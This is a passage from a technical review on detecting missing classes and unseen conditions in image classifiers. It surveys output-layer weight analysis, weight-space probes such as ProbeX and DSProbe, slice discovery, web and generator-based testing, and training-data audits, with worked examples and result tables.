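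Plain gradient descent does not cause such a shift, because each image's changes to the rows sum to zero, but other training methods can. For the same reason, a bias of −3 means little until the investigator compares it with the other biases.

Language models offer a larger test, because their final layer also has one row for each possible output. These outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), some of which hardly ever occur in the training text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of the tokens with long output rows in GPT-2 are rare. Long-tailed image classifiers show the opposite pattern. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found no correlation between row length and token frequency in another model, Qwen3.8-27B.

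The direction of a row seems to be more informative. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, reasoned that all untrained tokens receive similar updates, which move their rows away from the model's average output vector, so the rows should end up pointing the same way. They averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused to get a reference vector u, then calculated the cosine distance from each row w_k:

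d_k = 1 − (w_k · u) / (‖w_k‖ ‖u‖).

If u is (−1, −2), the rows (−2, −4) and (−0.5, −1) both have a distance of 0 despite their different lengths, while the row (2, 1) has a distance of 1.8. In OLMo, a language model with public training data, this distance correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in training.

The distance ranks the tokens but does not provide a cutoff, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% and prompted the model to repeat each one. Output-row distance selected the candidates for both Gemma 2B and Command R+. Gemma 2B gave a probability below 1% to 3,161 of its 5,117 candidates, while Command R+ did so for only 75 of 5,012.

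An image classifier usually has no output slots known to be empty, so an investigator would need another reference vector. One option is the negative of the average feature vector of some ordinary images, since training pushes an empty slot's weight row roughly in that direction. Denain and Steinhardt's missing-class models would be a good test if they kept the missing class's slot. Near-duplicate rows could also suggest missing classes, because weight decay can make the rows of several missing classes almost identical.

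A language model also has an input row for each token, and the training text never updates this row if the token doesn't appear in it. Some of the clearest results for language models come from these rows. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* examined them in four models. Among the tokens for high-valued bytes, exactly 13 had rows that were far too short, and these were the 13 that cannot occur in valid text. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* found about 936 tokens with very short rows in an OpenAI model. Image classifiers have no such rows to check because they take in pixels rather than class names.

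### When the output layer is no help

If the developers deleted the empty slot, there is no row to inspect. Counting the rows reveals the deletion only if the investigator knows how many there should be. A class outside the label set never had a row. Developers often replace the final layer when they adapt a network to a new task, and the new rows contain no record of the classes used in the earlier training.

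Some training methods deliberately remove the link between row length and class size. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) examines three of them: scaling every row to length 1, capping the length, and tuning weight decay, which shrinks large weights most. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, retraining the final layer made the lengths almost equal and left the rarest classes with slightly longer rows. *Subclass-balancing Contrastive Learning for Long-tailed Recognition* (2023) reports that the lengths can also even out under ordinary cross-entropy if the features come from a different training method. Scaling a row does not change its direction, so the first method would leave the cosine distance unchanged, but the others might not.

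An unseen data regime has no row of its own either. If every harmonica player in the training images had a blurred face, the harmonica row would still have had plenty of positive examples, so it should look normal.

### Learning from the weights of many networks

Hidden layers also change with the training data, but nobody knows in advance how a particular class will affect them. In weight-space learning, researchers therefore train many networks on known data, then train a second model to predict from a network's weights what its training data contained.

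In an early study, *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small networks with varying designs and settings on five image collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and clothing. A second model could predict much about how a network was trained, including which collection it had learned from, even from a small part of its weights. The most distinctive trait, however, was the method used to set the random starting weights.

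Two networks can also compute the same function with different weights. Suppose a hidden layer has one unit that responds to fur and another that responds to wheels. Swapping the two units, along with their connections to the next layer, leaves every output unchanged but changes the positions of their weights. A second model that has learned to read the fur unit's weights from the first position would then get the wheel unit's weights instead.

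Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, found that a network's training classes are much easier to predict from its weights when the networks share a starting point. They trained two groups of 500 small ResNets, each network on 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The networks in one group each started from their own random weights, while those in the other all started from a single network that had trained for one pass over the data on 25 different classes. A linear classifier then predicted from the weights which 25 of the 50 classes each network had trained on.

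The classifier's accuracy was 0.844 for networks with a common ancestor and 0.502 for those with separate random starts, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding a second family of networks, with a different ancestor, to the classifier's training set reduced accuracy on the first family from 0.844 to 0.752. With three extra families, it was 0.724.

Eilertsen and colleagues succeeded with networks trained from separate random starts, but they had thousands of networks to learn from, and telling digits from clothing is much easier than telling which 25 of 50 similar classes were present. More networks or a better method might therefore improve on 0.502. Still, the result is discouraging for networks that start from different random seeds, as Denain and Steinhardt's reference models do. Inspecting the output layer avoids part of this difficulty because each row belongs to a known class, and reordering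 the features does not change a row's length or bias.

### Probing a single layer

A linear classifier needs a separate weight for every combination of input weight and predicted class, which is impractical for large networks. Horwitz and colleagues' method, ProbeX, instead multiplies one layer's weight matrix by a set of learned vectors, called probes, and makes its prediction from the results. If X is the weight matrix and u_l is one of the 128 probes, the output is

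y = T Σ_l M_l ReLU(Vᵀ X u_l).

The vector X u_l is the layer's response to the probe. The matrix V compresses this response, M_l processes it separately for each probe, and T converts the sum into one score per class. A high score means the class was probably in the training data. Training adjusts the probes and the matrices V, M_l and T together. The probes need not resemble anything an image would produce.

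The test used 4,000 image classifiers, 1,000 from each of four pretrained ancestors. One ancestor is a ResNet-101 and the other three are vision transformers. One transformer was trained on labelled images, one (MAE) was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and one (DINO) was trained on unlabelled images by another method. The researchers fine-tuned (continued training) each classifier on a random 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. For each ancestor, they trained ProbeX on 700 classifiers, used 100 to choose settings such as the layer, and tested it on the remaining 200. ProbeX predicted whether each of the 100 classes had been used in fine-tuning, so guessing would be right half the time.

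ProbeX was right 84.2% of the time for ResNet, 88.5% for the supervised transformer, 76.5% for MAE and 70.5% for DINO. A method that used only summary statistics of the weights, such as their mean and variance, reached 63.1% for ResNet and between 50% and 53% for the transformers. The information about the training classes is therefore mostly in how the weights are arranged rather than in their overall size and spread.

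Probes can miss differences between networks. Suppose a layer's weight matrix X has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) in one network, and (1, 1) and (0, 1) in another. The probe (1, 0) gets the response (1, 0) from both. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, proved that such pairs always exist when there are fewer independent probes than inputs to the layer. Their method, MVProbe, also probes the matrix XᵀX, which records how similar the columns of X are. In the example, the responses from XᵀX are (1, 2) and (1, 1), so the two networks can be told apart. MVProbe combines four such views of the layer.

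### Subtracting the starting weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. If a weight starts at 0.500, it might be 0.503 in one network and 0.496 in another. The two values look almost the same until the starting value is subtracted, which leaves 0.003 and −0.004. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, therefore applied the four views to the change in the weights, a method they call DSProbe:

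Δ = W − W₀,

where W₀ is the ancestor's weight matrix. For the views based on XᵀX, they subtract W₀ᵀW₀ from WᵀW. A refined version, R-DSProbe, learns the matrix to subtract, starting from the average of the fine-tuned networks, so it does not need the ancestor's weights. These are the shares of correct answers, from Shin and colleagues' own runs of every method:

| Method | ResNet | Supervised transformer | MAE | DINO |
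|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 65.8% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| ProbeX with four times as many probes | 89.9% | 89.2% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| MVProbe | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| DSProbe | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| R-DSProbe | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

Subtracting the starting weights removed more than half of MVProbe's errors for ResNet, but it made no difference for DINO until the researchers refined the reference.

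Subtracting a fixed matrix only adds a constant to each probe's response, so Shin and colleagues tested whether MVProbe could learn the correction by itself. They added a trainable constant, starting from zero. Accuracy for ResNet was 91.11%, compared with 91.09% without the constant. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size as the ancestor's gave 91.19%. The improvement therefore depends on having a reference close to the weights that the networks share.

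The method also depends on grouping the networks correctly by ancestor. Simple clustering of the weights did this perfectly for the three families of transformers. When the researchers replaced 5% of the networks in each family's training set with networks from other families, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Replacing 10% lowered it by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

### Whether the probes used the output layer

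Shin and colleagues ran their probes on every layer, including the final one, and chose the layer that did best on the validation networks. The best layers were all hidden, and the researchers describe the final classifier as containing little information. This suggests that the probes did more than read off empty output slots, which would have added little to the first check.

That is surprising if the final layers had 100 rows in a fixed order, because half of the rows would then have had no matching class in the training data. A likely explanation is that each classifier had only 50 rows, so the same row could stand for lions in one network and tractors in another. The number of rows in the released classifiers would show whether this is correct. Either way, the hidden layers contain usable information about the training classes, so the method could still work if the developers had deleted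 a row or replaced the final layer.

### How many alarms would be false

An accuracy of 97.3% can still mean more false alarms than true finds when only one class is missing. The figure is the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct in a benchmark where half of the classes were absent from each network's fine-tuning data. Suppose instead that a network lacks one class out of 100, and that errors are equally likely in both directions. The other 99 classes would produce 99 × 0.0267, or about 2.6, false alarms on average. The method would flag the missing class 97.3% of the time, so there would be about 2.7 false alarms for each true find.

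A network with no missing class would also produce 2.7 false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, only about 7% of complete networks would produce none. DINO's accuracy of 79.1% would result in about 21 false alarms per network. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, even an accuracy of 97.3% would result in about 27.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real gaps, and accuracy at a single threshold does not show how good that trade-off is. A short list of flagged classes could still save work. With three or four, an investigator could check ten labelled images of each, at most 40 in total, instead of 1,000 images covering every class.

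The calculation is probably optimistic because the probes learned from networks that each lacked half of the classes, and their accuracy may not carry over to a network that lacks only one. Horwitz and colleagues point out that each class made up only 2% of a network's fine-tuning data, which already makes its trace weak. The share is 1% in a classifier with 100 equally common classes and 0.1% in one with 1,000.

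### What an investigator would need

The method needs hundreds of networks with known training classes, all fine-tuned from the same base model as the network being tested. Anyone who can fine-tune 700 such networks must have images of every class, so for a single classifier, measuring accuracy on each class would be easier and more reliable.

Weight-space learning makes more sense for searching a large public collection of models, which is what Horwitz and colleagues designed ProbeX for. They analysed about 250,000 models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face whose documentation named the model they came from, and found that 20 families accounted for half of them. Once trained for one of these families, the probes could quickly screen thousands of undocumented models. ProbeX must be retrained for each new family, but retraining on one layer takes less than ten minutes once the labelled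 networks exist.

The investigator also has to choose the classes in advance. Some evidence suggests that weights can reveal classes for which the second model had no examples, but it comes from image generators. Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX to match class names to the weights of Stable Diffusion models, each fine-tuned on five to ten images of a single class. It picked the right name from 30 new classes 89.8% of the time. In preliminary experiments with image classifiers, the same approach failed on new classes. Detecting a missing class is also harder than recognising the only class a model was fine-tuned on.

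A correct answer can still be misleading, because a class absent from fine-tuning may have been present in pretraining. The benchmark's ancestors were pretrained on ImageNet, which, like CIFAR-100, contains lions. A network fine-tuned without lions may therefore still have features for recognising them. Subtracting the ancestor's weights removes most of the information about pretraining, so R-DSProbe could correctly identify lions as missing from the fine-tuning data even though the network had been pretrained on hundreds of photographs of them.

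## Searching for gaps that nobody has named

An explanation map is computed from an image, so it can reveal a gap only if someone has supplied an image from that gap. An investigator who does not know what a classifier lacks, and has no normal models to compare it with, has to find such images first. They can come from a test set, the web, an image generator or the classifier itself. If the training data are available, the investigator can also look for the gap there.

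### Grouping the mistakes in a test set

Slice discovery, also called blind-spot discovery, looks for groups of similar images on which a classifier does badly. It needs test images with correct class labels, but no record of conditions such as snow or darkness. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built their method on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. A photograph and a fitting description get similar embeddings. Domino sorts the images into groups by maximising

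Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) P(z_i | j) [P(y_i | j) P(ŷ_i | j)]^γ,

where z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i its true class, ŷ_i the classifier's answer and j a group. The constant γ controls how much the labels and answers count compared with the image's appearance.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of an automobile as a truck, and the photograph looks equally typical of two equally common groups of automobiles. The classifier labels 80% of one group and 10% of the other as trucks. With γ = 0, the photograph has a 0.5 probability of belonging to each group. With γ = 1, its probability of belonging to the error-prone group rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89.

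Domino then names each group with the phrase whose embedding best matches what sets the group apart from the rest of its class. In 1,235 tests on photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, it identified 36% of the known problem groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare groups in photographs, it ranked the correct name first 35% of the time.

When a classifier relied on a misleading clue, however, Domino did worse than sorting the images by true class and predicted class. This sorting would also expose a missing class that still has an output, because the classifier would get every image of that class wrong. Slice discovery is more useful for an unseen data regime, for example if the test set includes harmonica players with clear faces but nobody has recorded which photographs show them.

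The method cannot find a gap that the test set shares with the training set. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution, and their rare groups made up between 1% and 10% of a class, so none was missing entirely. If neither set has a harmonica player with a clear face, there are no mistakes on such images to group. A condition that is present but rare may also be hard to find, since an ImageNet class has only 50 validation images, and 10% of those is five.

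Training images are a poor substitute for a test set. As Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, networks often fit their training images almost perfectly, so the few remaining mistakes reveal little about new images.

### How often the groups match real faults

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, planted blind spots in classifiers and checked whether four methods found them. They trained 100 classifiers on drawings of simple shapes and others on photographs. A blind spot counted as found if the method returned groups of images that each came mostly from that blind spot and together covered most of it. "Most" meant at least 80% for the drawings, but only 50% for the photographs.

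| Method | Blind spots found in drawings | Blind spots found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, groups images by their position on a two-dimensional map of the classifier's features and by the classifier's confidence. All four methods found far fewer blind spots in photographs, even though the criterion was easier to meet. They also did worse when a classifier had several blind spots.

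Plumb and colleagues planted the blind spots by mislabelling training images, which they found to be the most reliable method. A classifier trained on mislabelled zebras learns a definite wrong answer for them, whereas it would learn nothing about zebras if the training set had none. They leave open whether planted blind spots differ from natural ones, so these rates may not apply to missing data.

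Newer methods do better on such benchmarks. Yu and colleagues give each image a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximise

Σ_i w_i l_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij,

where l_i is the classifier's loss on image i, and q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. A limit on the sum of the weights keeps the group small. Suppose three unrelated images each have a loss of 3, and three images that are all neighbours of one another each have a loss of 2.5. With λ = 0.5, the unrelated images score 9 and the neighbours score 7.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 10.5, so the method picks the neighbours. On rare groups, 61% of its ten top-ranked images belonged to the planted group, compared with 53% for Domino.

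*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from possible explanations instead of clusters. A language model generates conditions that might cause mistakes, such as a bicycle at night, and adds others from image captions. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if mistakes become more likely as the score rises.

In tests on object detectors, an average of 73% of the ten top-ranked objects belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for the best competing method. Suggestions from general knowledge alone reached 62%, and those from captions alone reached 21%. The general-knowledge result is encouraging for finding unnamed gaps, because a language model can suggest a condition that none of the available images show.

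Checking the suggestion requires images. GH-ESD's test on cars heavily hidden by trees was inconclusive because there were too few examples, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test set limits what the method can discover. But a suggestion that nobody can test yet is still useful, because the investigator can use it to decide which photographs to collect.

### What people make of the groups

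Someone has to work out what the images in a group have in common, and they can easily get this wrong. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that returns only the other 10% could convince a viewer that the classifier fails on all such photographs.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) tested how often this kind of mistake happens. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object-recognition network did badly. The students described where they thought the network failed, and the researchers tested each description on other photographs that matched it. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that kind of object.

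| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. Groups that seemed to have a clear theme were no more reliable than the others. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

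The results support using Domino to generate ideas, but an investigator should test each idea on new images before collecting more training data. The network had no planted fault, so the study does not show how often people would recognise a missing class.

### Searching the web with descriptions

Language-guided testing can get around a gap in the test set by taking images from elsewhere. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision that searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. It works in a loop:

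1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve the closest images.
2. The classifier labels the images, and the user marks some of its answers as right or wrong and some images as off-topic.
3. AdaVision blends the embeddings of up to three of the images, preferring failures, with the embedding of the description, then searches again near the result.
4. A small classifier trained on the user's marks puts the likely failures first.
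5. When the user has found enough failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests new descriptions, based partly on those that worked well.

In one study, 40 people tested classifiers, object detectors and captioning systems for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. They found almost twice as many failures with the full tool as with a plain text search. Twelve found at least two kinds of failure with the full tool, compared with one person using the plain search.

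Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's descriptions with Domino's for six ImageNet classes, including bananas and brooms. They collected new photographs matching each description and measured how often two classifiers, including the large vision transformer ViT-H/14, failed on them.

| Photographs | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
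| ImageNet validation set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino, template captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's failure rates were close to those of ordinary ImageNet images, which seems to conflict with its good result in Johnson and colleagues' study. The captions may explain much of the difference, because students wrote the descriptions in that study and software generated them here. Many of the automatic captions made no sense or omitted the right object, and the table excludes those. The classifiers in this comparison were also stronger, so they made fewer mistakes for Domino to group.

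A high failure rate does not prove that a condition was absent from the training data. For example, users found that ViT-H/14 associated witches' hats with cauldrons, which is a misleading link rather than a gap. Further training on 600 of AdaVision's images raised accuracy on the problem descriptions from 72.6% to 91.2%. But training on 600 ordinary photographs of those classes raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on choosing the difficult cases.

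A much simpler search might be enough to find a missing class that still has an output. An investigator could retrieve ten photographs for each of the 1,000 class names and list the classes that the classifier never gets right. If the classifier recognises a class half the time, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all ten photographs wrong. Someone would then have to check the photographs for the listed classes, because retrieval can go wrong and some names are ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). This search would need no labelled images or reference models.

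Finding an unseen data regime this way is harder because a person or a language model has to describe the right condition. Gao and colleagues also warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for specialised subjects such as medical or satellite images, and that CLIP's searches get worse as descriptions get more complex.

### Generating the missing images

An image generator can produce conditions that are hard to find in photographs. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used one to add weather and style changes to pictures of ImageNet classes in small steps, such as from light to heavy snow. This shows roughly how severe a condition must be before a classifier fails.

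The generator's errors can look like gaps in the classifier. ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of the generated images even when no snow or other change was added, or 74% after the researchers had adapted the generator to ImageNet. Strong changes could also make the object unrecognisable. A filter based on CLIP and another vision model removed 88% of these unrecognisable images, along with 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only CLIP's match between image and text removed 90% of them, but also 36% of the good ones.

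### Looking for concepts that a classifier lacks

AnchorViz helps people explore a large unlabelled collection when they cannot describe what to look for. Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *AnchorViz*, designed it for text classifiers. A user drags one or more examples of a concept, such as restaurant menus, to the edge of a circle to make an anchor. Every other item moves towards the anchors it resembles:

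position = Σ_k (s_k / Σ_j s_j) V_k,

where s_k is the item's similarity to anchor k and V_k is the anchor's position. With anchors at the far right and far left, an item with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 sits halfway between the centre and the right edge. Colours show the classifier's predictions, so a page marked "recipe" among restaurant menus stands out as a likely mistake.

The researchers tested the tool on a classifier for web pages about cooking, after removing 25 of its 37 features so that it was blind to some concepts. It classified all its training pages correctly but only 75.8% of the test pages. Sixteen people then each spent 20 minutes looking for mistakes and found 41 on average. Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in feature-blindness errors, which remain even after the misclassified page is added to the training set. For 15 of the 16 people, these errors made up a larger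 share of the pages they found than of the pages chosen by any automatic sampling method.

Chen and colleagues then restored the missing features and retrained the classifier on the pages each person had found. Accuracy on the test pages improved for all 16 people, but only three of the retrained classifiers did better than classifiers trained on randomly chosen pages. The study also had no comparison group using another tool, so we don't know how much of the success came from AnchorViz and how much from human judgement.

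A missing image class may be a different kind of problem, because Cai and colleagues found that a network's features often separate classes it never saw. Adding examples would therefore probably correct many of the mistakes. Chen and colleagues call such mistakes ignorance errors, and they found more of them by picking the items the classifier was least sure about than by using the other methods. Picking uncertain items would miss an automobile that an image classifier confidently calls a truck, but anchors might reveal it if a user noticed automobiles labelled "truck".

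### Making images from the classifier itself

Feature synthesis generates images that strongly activate the classifier, so it needs no test images. In Casper and colleagues' tests, the best of these tools helped people identify planted triggers, while most explanation maps were little or no better than an edge detector at marking them. The tests did not cover missing classes.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses words to make the pictures easier to interpret. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, an image generator draws the result, and the classifier gives the drawing a probability p for the chosen class. DEXTER then adjusts the language model's input to reduce −log p plus a second term that keeps the search stable. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.8, −log p falls from 2.3 to 0.2. DEXTER keeps the drawings that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and a vision-language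 model writes a report on what they have in common.

DEXTER has been tested on biases and misleading clues, but apparently not on a missing class. In that case, it might find no drawing that the classifier assigns to the empty slot, which would be a clear warning. DEXTER is less promising for an unseen data regime because its generator adds details from its own training. A drawing of a harmonica player with a clear face, for example, would not show that the classifier was trained on such images.

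*CUBIC* (2025) also works without examples of mistakes. It measures how adding a concept to a class description shifts the description's embedding, then checks whether the shift points towards or away from the classifier's decision boundary. This can reveal which concepts influence the classifier, but the method applies to linear classifiers that use a vision-language model's embeddings.

### Auditing the training data

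If the training data are available, counting the labels against a written list of the classes the classifier is supposed to handle immediately shows which classes are missing. For Hodge and colleagues' traffic-sign detector, the official catalogues of European signs could serve as the list. A count above zero does not guarantee that a class is covered, because labels can be wrong, so looking at a few images from each class is worthwhile.

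Finding an unseen data regime also requires a list of conditions. With 1,000 classes, two kinds of light and four kinds of weather, there are 8,000 combinations, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would average 160 per combination. Many empty combinations will be harmless, such as a coral reef in the snow, but having no night images would be a serious gap for a classifier meant to work after dark.

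Most image collections have no record of such conditions, so software usually has to add one. ConceptSlicer, a tool described in *VISLIX* (2025), detects objects from a fixed list, such as people and buses, and uses them as metadata. *UDIS* (2021) mentions an open-source tool that checks image collections for bias in objects, gender and geography. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of people in a huge web collection, used three vision-language models to label pictures for perceived gender, then trained a dedicated classifier on 100,000 of the pictures.

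Errors in automatic labels can hide a gap. Suppose a class has 1,300 training images, none taken at night, and the labelling software wrongly marks 2% of them as night scenes. The count would be 26 instead of zero, so night scenes would look rare rather than absent. Looking at those 26 images would reveal the error within minutes.

The main limitation is the need to list conditions in advance. Plumb and colleagues point out that metadata helps only if developers anticipate which conditions will matter. A language model could generate more conditions, as in GH-ESD, but its output could also omit the important one.

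Comparing the training set with a different collection can reveal conditions that nobody listed. Neural networks can identify which large collection an image came from, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) identifies the differences between collections that make this possible. Its method can find these differences without labels.

People can make the same comparison by eye, but in Olson and colleagues' study of face photographs, their success depended on the features the software used to select similar photographs. Six of 15 people noticed that smiles were missing from the training set when the software used features from a general ImageNet network, compared with 13 of 15 when it used features trained to tell the two collections apart.
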